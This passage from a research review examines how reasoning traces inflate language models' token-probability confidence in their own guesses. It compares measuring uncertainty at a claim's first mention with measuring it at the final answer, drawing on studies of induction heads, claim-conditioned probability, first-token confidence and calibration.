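Now the model has to choose a box without knowing where the prize is. It picks at random, because the expert opened each box half the time. If it then applies the same rule to its own choice, it becomes certain of finding the prize in whichever box it picked, although the correct probability is still one half. Ortega and colleagues call this a self-delusion. They correct it by treating the model's own choices as interventions, written do(a). Since the model chose without knowing where the prize was, its choice carries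 no information about the prize's location, and P(prize in 1 | do(open 1)) = P(prize in 1) = ½.

They also simulated five slot machines. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert plays the best machine 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. An imitator that mistakes its own first play for the expert's should raise its probability that the machine it played is the best from 0.20 to 0.60, before it has seen any payout. In two of three runs of twenty plays, such an imitator spent most of its time on a wrong machine. When the imitator treated its plays as interventions, it ended up playing mostly the best machine in all three runs. Six short runs only illustrate the problem, but the arithmetic behind them applies generally.

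For language models, the hidden information is whatever the human writers knew. People who write that a bridge opened in 1889 have usually looked it up, so a model trained on their text learns to treat a stated year as reliable. It then treats a year that it drew at random from four candidates as equally reliable. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the rest of the context is informative, such as when the prompt includes a history of the bridge, and large when the context is ambiguous. They also argue that recorded human text can't in general teach a model to discount its own guesses, and that this would require an expert who responds to the model's choices during training.

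Later sentences that fit the guess don't corroborate it either. Human writers who get a date wrong may find that it clashes with the next fact they want to report. *Decoupling Token Roles in Autoregressive Pretraining* (2026) points out that a model's own text lacks this constraint, because the model generates whatever comes next to fit what is already there. The bridge trace would have read just as smoothly if the model had written 1891 instead of 1889.

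The argument from hidden information applies less well to mathematics, where the question contains everything needed for the answer and the trace works it out. A correct calculation is a good reason for confidence in its result, even though the model wrote it. Real models can gain information from their own working, unlike the ideal reasoner in Ortega and colleagues' analysis, which draws every inference without effort.

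### How copying raises the probability of a claim

Part of the rise can come from copying earlier text, without any inference about the world. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes attention heads that attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, and make that token more likely to come next. After "A B ... A", such an induction head raises the probability of B. When the bridge trace reaches "opened in" again, an induction head can attend to the 1889 that followed the earlier "in" and raise its probability. The paper defines induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, so the definition doesn't depend on whether the text is true or meaningful.

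In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured how repeating a sentence changes the probability a model assigns to its tokens. For example, they compared the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges. I love". They also repeated whole sentences up to 100 times. A single earlier copy raised the probability of more than 90 per cent of tokens, both in ordinary sentences and in strings of random words. Further copies raised it more, until it levelled off. The probability rose faster for sentences that were more likely to begin with. Guesses are therefore especially prone to this effect, because a model tends to guess what it already assigns a high probability.

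Xu and colleagues used a model with 750 million parameters and repeated each sentence word for word, immediately after the original. In reasoning traces, models usually reword a claim when they repeat it, and other text separates the two versions. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) reports that ordinary models copy less accurately as the distance to the original grows, so the boost from repetition may be weaker in a long trace. But copying doesn't require identical wording. In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) found a separate set of heads that copy whole words by meaning and handle tasks such as translation. When they disabled the heads that copy token by token, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied exactly.

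Copying is mostly useful, because a model has to repeat names from the user's question and carry the result of its reasoning into its answer. *When Reasoning Traces Conflict with Evidence* (2026) shows how heavily answers depend on the trace. The experiment gave Qwen3 models questions from HotpotQA with relevant and irrelevant passages, then removed parts of the input just before the answer. The 14-billion-parameter model matched the reference answer 53.2 per cent of the time with the full input, 50.6 per cent with only the trace, and 43.6 per cent with the passages but no trace. If the model can answer about as well from the trace alone, the probability of its answer probably depends mainly on how clearly the trace points to a single answer.

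### Implicit answer conditioning

Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, studied how this affects the ranking of right and wrong answers. They tested vision-language models, which take images as well as text, on four data sets. OK-VQA contains picture questions that require outside knowledge, MathVista contains visual mathematics problems, and MMMU-Pro-Vision contains expert-level questions. Oxford-IIIT Pet, where the task is to identify the breed of a cat or dog, served as a control because reasoning hardly helps with it.

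The experiment compared four models with and without a prompt to reason step by step, and Qwen3-VL-8B with a version trained to reason. The table gives the PRR of the answer's probability for the Qwen3-VL-8B models, with accuracy in brackets.

| Data set | No reasoning | Prompted to reason | Trained to reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford-IIIT Pet | 0.710 (79.3%) | 0.231 (76.2%) | 0.120 (77.2%) |
| OK-VQA | 0.525 (55.9%) | 0.241 (52.1%) | 0.110 (56.0%) |
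| MMMU-Pro-Vision | 0.450 (38.1%) | 0.123 (46.0%) | 0.357 (56.6%) |
| MathVista | 0.432 (63.6%) | 0.219 (70.4%) | 0.011 (80.3%) |

Prompted reasoning also lowered this PRR in the other three models on every data set. On MathVista, the reasoning-trained model answered 80 per cent of the questions correctly, but its answer probabilities ranked right answers above wrong ones hardly better than chance. Agreement between separate runs ranked them much better.

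MMMU-Pro-Vision is a partial exception. The reasoning-trained model lost only about 0.09 of PRR there, and the PRR of a related measure, sequence entropy, rose from 0.447 to 0.556. Sequence entropy is the average negative log probability of the answers over ten sampled runs. Averaging over ten traces might dilute the influence of any one of them, but that can't fully explain the rise, because the same measure's PRR fell from 0.440 to 0.036 on MathVista.

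Text-only models show a similar pattern. In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Obscures Hallucination Cues in Large Language Models*, Cheng, Su and colleagues (2025) gave multiple-choice science questions to a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning raised its accuracy from 67 to 88 per cent and cut the entropy over the options to less than a tenth, but AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.70. Results like this may arise because reasoning corrects the errors that were easy to detect and leaves the hard ones, which would worsen the ranking without making any individual reading worse. The pet data count against this as a general explanation, since accuracy fell slightly there and PRR fell further than on any other data set.

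Welch and colleagues attribute the damage to what they call implicit answer conditioning. The trace already states or implies the final answer before the model gives it, so the answer's tokens become predictable whether or not the answer is right. To track this, they stopped MathVista traces at successive points and computed the probability of the final answer given the trace so far, minus its probability with no trace. The average increase was almost the same for right and wrong answers.

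PRR depends only on the order of the answers, so an equal average rise doesn't by itself explain why it falls. The gains must also differ from one answer to the next for reasons unrelated to correctness. Suppose two right answers start at 0.70 and 0.60 and two wrong ones at 0.50 and 0.40, which is a perfect ranking. The right ones then gain 0.10 and 0.30, and the wrong ones 0.35 and 0.05. Both pairs gain 0.20 on average, but a wrong answer at 0.85 now outranks a right one at 0.80, and AUROC falls from 1 to 0.75.

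How often the trace mentions the answer may partly explain these uneven gains. On OK-VQA, answers that appeared more often in the trace had higher final probabilities, even among wrong answers. The number of mentions correlated positively with measures based on answer tokens across data sets and models, but its correlation with agreement and with the model's stated confidence was close to zero.

Longer traces, by contrast, went with lower confidence after controlling for correctness. Welch and colleagues conclude that length doesn't drive the inflation. They are probably right, but hard questions produce both long traces and low confidence, which could hide a small upward effect of length. The correlation between mentions and confidence has a similar weakness, because a model that favours an answer from the start may mention it more often.

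### Removing the answer from the trace

To separate cause from correlation, Welch and colleagues edited the traces. For the 3,900 OK-VQA questions where Qwen3-VL-8B's trace contained its eventual answer, they replaced every exact occurrence of that answer with a mask symbol and recomputed the answer's probability. As a control, they masked an equal number of randomly chosen tokens instead. Because the answer stays fixed, neither edit can change accuracy.

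| PRR on OK-VQA | No reasoning | Full trace | Answer masked | Random tokens masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer probability | 0.498 | 0.141 | 0.475 | 0.210 |
| Perplexity | 0.469 | 0.075 | 0.436 | 0.146 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.481 | 0.071 | 0.329 | 0.137 |

Masking the answer recovered about 94 per cent of the loss for answer probability, compared with 19 per cent for random masking. For mean token entropy, masking the answer recovered 63 per cent. This is the best evidence that the written answer causes much of the loss, and it rules out the idea that reasoning merely leaves harder errors behind.

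The comparison with no reasoning is looser, because the model sometimes gives a different answer when it doesn't reason. Masking also changes what the probability measures. The model has to predict the masked answer from the image, the question and the rest of the trace, so the new score reflects how well these support the answer. That score may be more useful than the original, but it isn't the model's confidence before it reasoned.

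The same test on MathVista gave a much weaker result. PRR for answer probability was 0.522 without reasoning and 0.115 with it. Masking the answer raised it only to 0.200, and random masking lowered it to −0.032, slightly worse than chance. Welch and colleagues suggest that masking disrupts tokens the mathematics depends on. If the answer is 3, deleting every 3 may also delete parts of the calculation. If both kinds of masking do similar harm, it is fairer to compare them with each other. Masking the answer beat random masking by 0.23 on MathVista, close to the 0.27 on OK-VQA.

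Another reason masking recovers so little on MathVista is that a derivation can determine the answer without stating it. A trace that ends with "12 minus 9" leaves little doubt that 3 comes next. The heads that copy by meaning may have a similar effect on OK-VQA, where a trace can describe the answer in other words. Exact masking leaves both the derivation and the paraphrase in place, so it probably underestimates implicit answer conditioning.

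Welch and colleagues also tested an extreme case on 200 MathVista questions. They asked the model to reason and answer several times in one conversation, keeping all its earlier reasoning and answers in the context. After a single round, the answer's log probability rose almost to zero (a probability close to 1), although the model was not becoming more accurate.

### When a rise in confidence is earned

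Confidence should rise when the reasoning is sound. A model asked for 13 × 745 may start with several candidate answers, work through the multiplication and finish with almost all its probability on 9,685. The trace makes this answer predictable too, but here the high confidence reading is correct. The multiplication would also have lowered the probability of a wrong candidate, which the railway remark in the bridge trace could not do.

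Bayesian statistics makes this precise with the martingale property. If b is a current belief and Δb the change that further reasoning will bring, then

E[Δb | b = p] = 0 for every p.

If someone is 40 per cent sure of the answer to a multiplication and then calculates it reliably, their confidence will end at 1 four times in ten and at 0 six times in ten, which averages 0.4. Individual beliefs can change a lot, but nobody should be able to predict from the starting belief alone whether they will rise or fall on average.

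In *Martingale Score*, He, Shirado and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's current belief predicts how that belief will change as it reasons. Six models worked through forecasting questions, contested opinions from Reddit and decisions on whether to accept academic papers. A separate model rated the belief expressed at each stage, and the researchers regressed the change in belief on the starting belief. The slope should be zero, but it was positive in 51 of 54 set-ups with step-by-step reasoning, so beliefs tended to move further in the direction they already leaned. The average slope was 0.037 for forecasts and 0.103 for opinions. At a slope of 0.1, a belief of 0.8 gains 0.03 more per step than a belief of 0.5.

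A positive slope shows that something is wrong with the model's beliefs, but the problem could be the starting belief or the final one. A model that starts out too cautious should move away from the middle as it reasons. The forecasts suggest that the movement was harmful, since set-ups with slopes further from zero also had worse Brier scores. However, Zhonghao He and colleagues measured beliefs expressed in text and did not systematically study models trained by reinforcement learning to reason.

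Token probability can satisfy the martingale property and still mislead. Suppose 40 per cent of traces settle on 1889 and end with its probability at 0.97, while the rest end with it at about 0.02. The average is still 0.40, so the readings are coherent forecasts of the model's answer, but they carry no information about the bridge's actual date.

In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) asked seven models the questions in MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, with and without reasoning. Confidence rose with reasoning in every model, and rose more for wrong answers than for right ones. Part of that difference may be because wrong answers started with lower confidence and had more room to rise. The questions where a model chose the same option both times help show whether the added confidence was earned, because reasoning could not have improved accuracy on them. On those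 questions, expected calibration error increased in all seven models, rising from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B.

For GPT-4o, the increase on those questions was only from 0.07 to 0.09. Over all questions, its ECE fell from 0.13 to 0.11 because reasoning also made it more accurate, so much of its added confidence was justified. Uncertainty measured late in the trace may also still be somewhat informative. In one example of coherent but mistaken reasoning, the wrong option had a probability of 94 per cent, compared with over 99 per cent where the reasoning was correct.

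The strongest evidence that reasoning can improve a model's confidence estimates comes from stated confidence. *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that reasoning models stated better-calibrated confidence than comparable models without reasoning in 33 of 36 settings. Calibration improved as the trace went on, and the paper attributes the gains to exploring alternatives and backtracking. This is compatible with Welch and colleagues' findings, which concern token probability rather than stated confidence, and ranking rather than calibration. A model that seriously considers 1894 in its trace also has a reason to doubt 1889 that it would not get from only repeating 1889.

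However, a model's stated confidence doesn't always draw on its trace. *The Mirage of Calibrated Confidence* (2026) hid increasing shares of the trace from vision-language models before they stated their confidence. In every model, confidence rose again once the whole trace was hidden, so no model consistently relied on what it had written. Confidence that doesn't draw on the trace may escape the inflation that repetition causes, but it can also miss a good reason for doubt in the trace.

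## The case for measuring where a claim first appears

In the Alder Bridge trace, the probability of 1889 rises from 0.40 at the first mention to 0.97 in the final answer without any new evidence about the date. The 0.40 is therefore the better guide to whether the date is right.

Vazhentsev and colleagues distinguish conditional from unconditional confidence. Their distinction suggests that, in general, the best place to measure uncertainty is just before a claim enters the text, the last point at which the alternatives are still open. Measuring there also takes only a single run and no training.

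If this view is right, measurements taken where a claim is first mentioned should rank true claims above false ones better than later measurements of the same claims. The experiments closest to testing this prediction used measurements at first tokens, which are easier to find than first mentions.

### The first token of a false passage

Snel and Oh (2025), in *First Hallucination Tokens Are Different from Conditional Ones*, used RAGTruth, a collection of model responses based on supplied documents in which annotators had marked the passages that the document contradicts or doesn't support. Snel and Oh recomputed the token distributions for responses by Mistral-7B-Instruct and three Llama 2 chat models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They then calculated how well various scores separate the tokens at each position in a marked passage (first, second and so on) from all the tokens outside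 marked passages.

Entropy detected the first token of a false passage with an AUROC close to 0.8 in all four models. For later tokens, every score tested was only slightly better than chance. The median false passage was six to eight tokens long, so most of its tokens were hard to distinguish from ordinary text. Detection of the first token also varied greatly between responses, so a single reading is unreliable even there.

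Some of the drop after the first token has little to do with whether the claim is false. Once a model has written "Santa", "Cruz" is easy to predict whether or not Santa Cruz is the right place. The comparison group may also make the first token look more informative than it is. Many tokens outside false passages are function words or the ends of longer words, which have low entropy. A false passage often starts at a name or a number, where entropy tends to be high even if the name or number is correct. Snel and Oh did compare false passages with tokens from early in unmarked text, but a stricter test would compare the first tokens of false details with the first tokens of true ones.

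A detector can partly make up for the weak signal in later tokens by reading them together with their neighbours. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection*, Itkin (2026) found that a word in RAGTruth has a 90 per cent chance of being false if the previous word is false, and a 0.6 per cent chance otherwise. A small network that read 33 features of each word in sequence had an AUROC of 0.840, against 0.730 for a classifier that judged each word separately. This fits the idea that the start of a false passage helps a detector recognise the rest. However, a network that read only backwards did slightly better than one that read only forwards (0.817 against 0.802), so the text after a word was at least as useful as the text before it. Itkin attributes this to some of the features already summarising the earlier text.

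### The first token of a short answer

Gabriel and Wang (2026), in *The First Token Knows*, tested first tokens on factual questions with short answers. The model answers once, always taking the most probable token. The score comes from the first token with any content, after skipping spaces, punctuation and openings such as "Answer:". Gabriel and Wang take the 100 most probable tokens at that position, rescale their probabilities to add up to one, compute the entropy H, and define first-token confidence as

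φ = 1 − H / log K, with K = 100.

The score, φ, is 1 if a single token has all the probability and 0 if all 100 are equally likely. In the bridge example, probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 give φ = 0.72. If 1889 has a probability of 0.97 at the final answer and each of the other years has 0.01, φ is 0.96. φ is 0.72 in the first case even though the most likely year has a probability of only 0.40, so it is useful for ranking answers but isn't the probability that an answer is right.

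They compared φ with agreement on 1,000 factual questions each from PopQA and TriviaQA, which the models answered without looking anything up. To measure agreement, each model wrote ten more answers to each question, and a second model counted how many meant the same as the original. The table gives AUROC for predicting whether the original answer was correct.

| Data set | Model | First-token confidence | Agreement | Stated confidence |
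|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.887 | 0.874 | 0.632 |
| PopQA | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.842 | 0.775 | 0.701 |
| PopQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.895 | 0.867 | 0.782 |
| TriviaQA | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.794 | 0.778 | 0.614 |
| TriviaQA | Mistral-7B-v0.3 | 0.727 | 0.724 | 0.696 |
| TriviaQA | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.772 | 0.741 | 0.774 |
| Mean | | 0.820 | 0.793 | 0.700 |

First-token confidence's lead over agreement was statistically significant in only three of the six cases, so Gabriel and Wang sensibly conclude that it matches agreement with about an eleventh as much generation. They also argue that it captures most of the information in agreement, because the two scores correlate at 0.67 on average and combining them adds only 0.021 to AUROC. But that gain is nearly as large as first-token confidence's 0.027 lead over agreement, so the extra samples do add some information.

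The close match is unsurprising when a model answers immediately, because the first token's probabilities largely show the distribution from which the ten short answers are drawn. The match may not hold when the model reasons first, since the probabilities for the final answer's first token then depend on one particular trace.

Another problem with applying φ inside a trace is that it doesn't depend on which year the model writes. φ is based on entropy, so it is 0.72 whether the model writes 1889, which had a probability of 0.40, or 1887, which had 0.10. This didn't matter in the experiment, where the model always took the most probable token, but models usually sample their reasoning traces. At a first mention in a sampled trace, the probability of the year the model wrote adds information that entropy leaves out.

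### From first tokens to first mentions

Neither experiment compares a first mention with a later one. In Snel and Oh's study, the later tokens continue a false passage rather than repeat it. In Gabriel and Wang's study, the model states its answer once, so the token they measure is part of both the first mention and the final answer. Their result is equally good evidence for measuring at the final answer, provided no reasoning comes before it.

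No published study appears to have followed the same claims through long reasoning traces and compared how well uncertainty at the first and later mentions separates true claims from false ones. Researchers could do this with any open model by collecting traces that state a claim several times, labelling each claim as true or false, and computing AUROC at every mention. They would need separate analyses for traces that check the claim and traces that only repeat it.

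*You should evaluate your language model on marginal likelihood over tokenisations* (2021) reports that a model finds a word much easier to predict once the word has already appeared in the document. This finding is about words in general and doesn't distinguish true claims from false ones.

In *TERMINATOR*, Nagle, Saydaliev and colleagues (2026) studied where answers first appear in long traces so that they could stop models from reasoning after finding their answer. They aligned 3,200 traces on mathematics, science and coding problems at the point where each first reached its eventual answer, then averaged the model's token-level confidence around that point. The average changed sharply there, but the change was hard to see in a single trace. The analysis combined right and wrong answers, so it doesn't show whether confidence at that point can distinguish them.

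A more serious difficulty for the view is that a first mention already depends on everything before it. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *LoRU* with two-step factual questions. They supplied a first-step answer that was correct, wrong but similar to the correct one, or wrong and dissimilar. Llama-3.1-8B then answered the second step, and they scored its answer twice, once with the earlier step in the context and once after a direct question that assumed the first answer. Confidence was higher with the earlier step in 63.7 per cent of 1,042 cases. The average rise in log probability was 0.30 per token, equivalent to multiplying a token's probability by about 1.35.

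The experiment excluded second answers copied from the context, so the rise in confidence occurred before the model had written the claim anywhere. The rise was also not reliably smaller after a dissimilar wrong answer than after a correct one. The two prompts differ in wording and length, which may account for some of the effect. Even so, the result suggests that an earlier mistake about something else can make confidence too high at a claim's first mention.

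In mathematics, a calculation usually determines the answer before the model first writes it. If the model set up the wrong equation, the alternatives were open when it chose the equation, and the first mention of the result may show almost no doubt. A defender of measuring at the first mention can reasonably reply that the rule applies to each claim the answer depends on, including the equation. But this requires many measurements instead of one, and some way to combine them.

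### Doubt about wording and doubt about facts

High entropy at a first mention may also be unrelated to whether the claim is true. *Fact-Checking the Output of Large Language Models via Token-Level Uncertainty Quantification* (Fadeeva, Rubashevskii and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three kinds of uncertainty that a single next-token distribution mixes together. Partway through a biography, a model's probability may be split over whether to give the person's graduation year or field of study next, whether to call the field "art" or "painting", or whether the person studied painting or sculpture. Only the third kind bears on whether the text is true.

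Their claim-conditioned probability (CCP) tries to isolate that doubt. At each word, it takes the ten most probable alternatives and substitutes each into the text. A natural language inference model, which judges whether one statement entails or contradicts another, compares each new version with the original. Then

CCP(word) = P(alternatives that entail the original) / P(alternatives that entail or contradict it).

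The word the model wrote counts as one of the alternatives that entail the original. Alternatives that neither entail nor contradict the original are left out, because they would start a different kind of claim.

Suppose the bridge trace has reached "The Alder Bridge opened in" and the model gives a probability of 0.24 to 1889, 0.18 to 1894, 0.12 to 1891, 0.06 to 1887, 0.20 to "spring" and 0.20 to "stages". The ordinary probability of 1889 is 0.24. CCP excludes "spring" and "stages" because they are compatible with any year, but counts the other three years because they contradict 1889. It is therefore 0.24/0.60 = 0.40. Synonyms of the chosen word would be added to the numerator and raise CCP. To get an uncertainty score for a whole claim, Fadeeva and colleagues multiply the CCPs of its words, with function words set to 1, and subtract the product from 1.

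They tested CCP on English biographies of famous people, using an automatic fact-checker with access to Wikipedia to label the claims.

| Model | CCP (AUROC) | Token probability (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7b | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| Vicuna 13b | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Jais 13b | 0.71 | 0.64 |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 0.58 | 0.54 |

On 100 Vicuna claims that people had labelled, CCP scored 0.78 and entropy, the next best uncertainty measure, scored 0.69. So removing doubt about wording helps, though it increased running time by 8 per cent in the test.

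All the methods did worse when Fadeeva and colleagues included sentences from further into a biography. The researchers suggest that models begin with well-known facts and move on to harder ones. The scores could also have fallen because models were confident in claims that built on earlier mistakes, and the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations. Most of the later claims were new to the text, so measuring claims when they first appeared did not prevent the decline.

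*Can Your Uncertainty Scores Detect Hallucinated Entity?* (Yeh, Kamachee and colleagues, 2025) examined smaller units. Its data set, HalluEntity, divides 157 biographies written by ChatGPT into 18,785 units such as names, dates and short phrases, 15 per cent of them false. When Llama3-8B scored the text, token probability, entropy and CCP each had an AUROC of 0.57. CCP may have lost its advantage because Llama was scoring another model's writing. Fadeeva and colleagues had warned that this practice gives biased results.

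The pattern of errors counts against simply looking for early doubt. Of the first six words of a sentence, 9 per cent were false, compared with 36 per cent of the last six. Token probability raised more false alarms near the start of sentences and missed more errors near the end. A model's uncertainty is often high at the start of a sentence, but the earlier wording has narrowed its options by the time it reaches the detail most likely to be wrong.

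Focus performed best in this comparison, with an AUROC of 0.78. It adds to each token's uncertainty a share of the uncertainty of earlier tokens, weighted by the model's attention to them, so early uncertainty affects the scores of later words. This is close to what Vazhentsev and colleagues recommend. But Focus also ignores everything except names and other keywords, and HalluEntity counts words like "he" and "on" as true units, so some of Focus's lead probably comes from that filter. Carrying uncertainty forward also has a drawback, since Focus missed fewer errors towards the end of sentences but flagged more true details there.

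### When the first mention is only a guess

Reasoning models often write down a claim in order to test it, and uncertainty measured at the first mention can't reflect the result. Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025) examined this in *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models*, using long traces on questions about internet standards. In traces where the question was sound but the model's final answer was false, the model still corrected 42 per cent of its own factual errors, rejected another 13 per cent and adopted 46 per cent.

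The view has more trouble with claims that survive a good check than with claims the model abandons. If the model doubted a claim at first and later dropped it, the early doubt was justified. But if the model guesses at 13 × 745 and then confirms the guess by multiplying, the probability measured at the guess is too low. A defender could limit the rule to claims the model never checks, but someone would then have to decide whether a passage is a real check, like the multiplication, or only looks like one, like the remark about the railway station. That requires judging the reasoning, which is much harder than reading a probability.

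The traces also show that doubt doesn't always disappear after the first mention. Traces with false answers contained an average of 37 hedging words, such as "perhaps" and "maybe", compared with 17 in traces with correct answers. The traces with false answers were longer, but they still had about 1.6 times as many hedges per token. Lu and colleagues argue that repeated reflection raises the model's confidence in its false claims. They base this on the text of the traces, not on token probabilities, so their evidence can't show how confidence at a first mention compares with confidence later.

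### Falsehoods the model never doubts

Some false claims have a high probability from the start. *A Survey on Uncertainty Quantification of Large Language Models* (2024) notes that a model trained on faulty or insufficient data may put most of its probability on a wrong answer. If many web pages in its training data wrongly said that the Alder Bridge opened in 1889, the model might give that year a probability of 0.95 before it wrote anything. Gabriel and Wang accept that first-token confidence won't reliably catch such errors and recommend combining it with retrieval or human review.

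This limits how much the first mention can reveal, but it is a poor reason to measure at the final answer instead. Later mentions will usually be at least as confident, and separate runs will tend to give the same wrong year. Measuring later helps only if the trace introduces something that conflicts with the claim, such as a calculation or a retrieved document.

Hidden states may also contain signs of uncertainty that the output probabilities don't show. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a small Qwen model's sampled answers to a mathematics question agreed on a wrong answer, while its hidden state lay close to a direction associated with uncertainty. One example proves little, but it is a reason to try probes at the tokens where an answer appears.

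### Finding the first mention

The rule also requires finding the first mention, which is difficult because models paraphrase. Nagle and colleagues first tried to locate answers by pattern matching, but got many false matches. An early "3" in a mathematics trace, for example, may be part of the question or an unrelated step. They then used a reasoning model to extract the final answer, identify the earliest passage that arrives at it, and check that passage. If the check failed, the model tried again, and they discarded traces where it never succeeded.

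Longer text also requires separating one claim from another. Fadeeva and colleagues used GPT-4 to split biographies into simple statements, then matched the words of each statement to the original tokens. The matching failed for about 5 per cent of the statements from Vicuna 13b. That loss is tolerable for a research data set, but the missing claims may be the ones with complicated wording. Matching would probably be harder in a trace that states, revises and restates a claim over thousands of tokens.

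Nagle and colleagues start from the finished answer and search backwards, because nobody knows which of several candidates will be the final answer until the model gives it. This works for auditing a completed trace, but a monitor that runs during generation would have to record an uncertainty reading for every candidate as it appears, including those the model later abandons, and track which later statements refer to which candidate.

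## The case for measuring at or after the final answer

The final answer is easier to find than the first mention, which often has to be picked out from several candidates. The final answer comes last, usually in a set format. Users also act on the final answer. Someone who asks when the Alder Bridge opened will use the year in the reply, so the model's uncertainty about a year it later dropped is of little use to them.

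The main argument for waiting is that the model can draw on all its reasoning, including its checks and retractions, only at the end. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two quantities. Before reasoning, a model can at best estimate P(right | question), the chance that a run on this question will succeed. After answering, it can estimate P(right | question, trace, answer), the chance that this particular run succeeded.

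A forecaster who uses information properly can't do worse on average by estimating later. If q is the chance of a right answer given everything the forecaster knows, the best possible expected Brier score is the average of q(1 − q), and learning more can't raise that average. Suppose a model gets a question right in 60 per cent of runs. Before a run, the best forecast is 0.6, with an expected Brier score of 0.24. If half the runs end in a successful check, and 90 per cent of those are right compared with 30 per cent of the rest, then forecasting 0.9 after a successful check and 0.3 otherwise lowers the expected Brier score to 0.15 and raises AUROC across the runs from 0.5 to 0.81.

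Models aren't ideal forecasters, though. In the bridge trace, the token probability of 1889 rises to 0.97, when a proper forecast would have stayed at 0.40. A late measure can be better in principle, but in practice that depends on how well it uses the trace.

### Three late measures

Answer-token likelihood is the probability of the answer's own tokens, given the question and the trace:

log P(answer | question, trace) = Σ log p(aₜ | question, trace, a₁ … aₜ₋₁),

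where aₜ is the t-th token of the answer. For multiple-choice questions, researchers can have the model reply with a single letter and rescale the probabilities of the letters to add up to 1. The formula also works on part of a trace. *PiCSAR* (2025) recomputes the likelihood of the final answer after every sentence, but the late measure uses the whole trace.

Another option is to ask the model whether its answer is right and measure how likely it is to say yes. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) called this P(True) in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*. Their prompt repeats the question, presents the model's answer as a proposed answer, and offers two options, (A) True and (B) False. The score is the probability the model gives to (A), so the model doesn't have to write anything.

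Kadavath and colleagues tested models with up to 52 billion parameters on trivia, arithmetic, word problems and code. With no worked examples in the prompt, P(True) was poorly calibrated and usually close to 50 per cent. Adding examples mainly improved calibration rather than ranking. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, at least when the answers were short. They noted that models tend to rate their own answers as plausible, and that a model has no explicit way to distinguish its own text from anyone else's.

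The method has changed little since. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) adds up the probabilities of several spellings of "True" and "False", such as the capitalised forms. On science questions, a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was poorly calibrated with both this method (an ECE of 0.32 or 0.34, depending on the prompt) and averaged answer-token likelihood (0.38), though this method did better.

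To measure verbal confidence, *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows models a question, its options and their earlier answer, then asks them to choose, without reasoning, one of ten classes from "No chance" (0.0–0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9–1.0). Yoon and colleagues also use ten classes, but they have the model reason about its confidence before stating it. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) reports that the procedure can change whether stated or token-based confidence is the better measure, even when the answers stay the same. It also describes studies that reached opposite conclusions about the two measures.

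### Confidence before and after answering

Kale (2026), in *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models*, asked models how likely they were to answer a question correctly, then asked how likely their answer was to be right once they had given it. The study covered GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and five open models, with 1,800 questions each on facts, logic and mathematics. Confidence stated after answering was better calibrated and better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones in nearly every setting, but most of the gains were modest. They were largest in mathematics, where working out the answer gives the model the most new information. On logic questions, the two closed models' confidence before answering gave the better ranking.

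Finlay and colleagues' experiments allow a cleaner comparison because the researchers trained models to state their confidence either before reasoning or after answering. Two of the training methods differed in this timing but used the same target, the share of sampled runs on a question that were right. The table gives the AUROC of the stated confidence for models with 7 and 30 billion parameters.

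| Data set | 7B, before | 7B, after | 30B, before | 30B, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BigMathDigits (mathematics) | 0.681 | 0.793 | 0.508 | 0.787 |
| GPQA (expert science) | 0.553 | 0.622 | 0.571 | 0.733 |
| TriviaQA (facts) | 0.606 | 0.840 | 0.495 | 0.868 |
| SimpleQA (hard facts) | 0.557 | 0.657 | 0.487 | 0.683 |

The late score ranked answers better in all eight cases. Some of the gap probably comes from a failure of training, because a model should be able to rank answers better than chance from the question alone. Finlay and colleagues found that early confidence tends to collapse to a handful of values when a model learns it alongside other goals. On BigMathDigits, the early score was slightly better calibrated than the late one, as would be expected of a nearly constant score close to the average accuracy.

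The CALIBER method trains a model to state its confidence twice, once early and once late. The early number has to match the share of runs that succeed, and the late one has to match whether this run succeeded. On the three data sets outside its training, the 7B model's confidence shifted by a small but useful amount between the two statements, rising by an average of 5.0 percentage points when the answer was right and falling by 3.6 when it was wrong.

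These experiments compare the end of the trace with the moment before the model has written anything. They don't measure confidence at the first mention, so a reading there could still be better than both.

### Stated confidence with and without reasoning

Measuring uncertainty at or after the final answer is of little use if the model hasn't reasoned first. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested this with a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model they could force to answer immediately. They used 270 open-ended questions: 125 mathematics problems from GSM8K and AIME 2024, and 145 questions from TriviaQA, SimpleQA and MMLU.

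Podolak and Verma varied how much the model reasoned before answering. The model always gave its answer and then its confidence, from 0 to 100 per cent. When the reasoning ended early, they appended "Wait," to make the model continue, and when it reached the token budget, they cut it off.

Without reasoning, the model was overconfident, and its stated confidence had an AUROC of only 0.56. A reasoning budget of 100 to 500 tokens raised AUROC to 0.80 and accuracy from 41 to 63 per cent. Average confidence stayed near 95 per cent for right answers and fell to about 80 per cent for wrong ones. With longer reasoning, AUROC reached 0.88.

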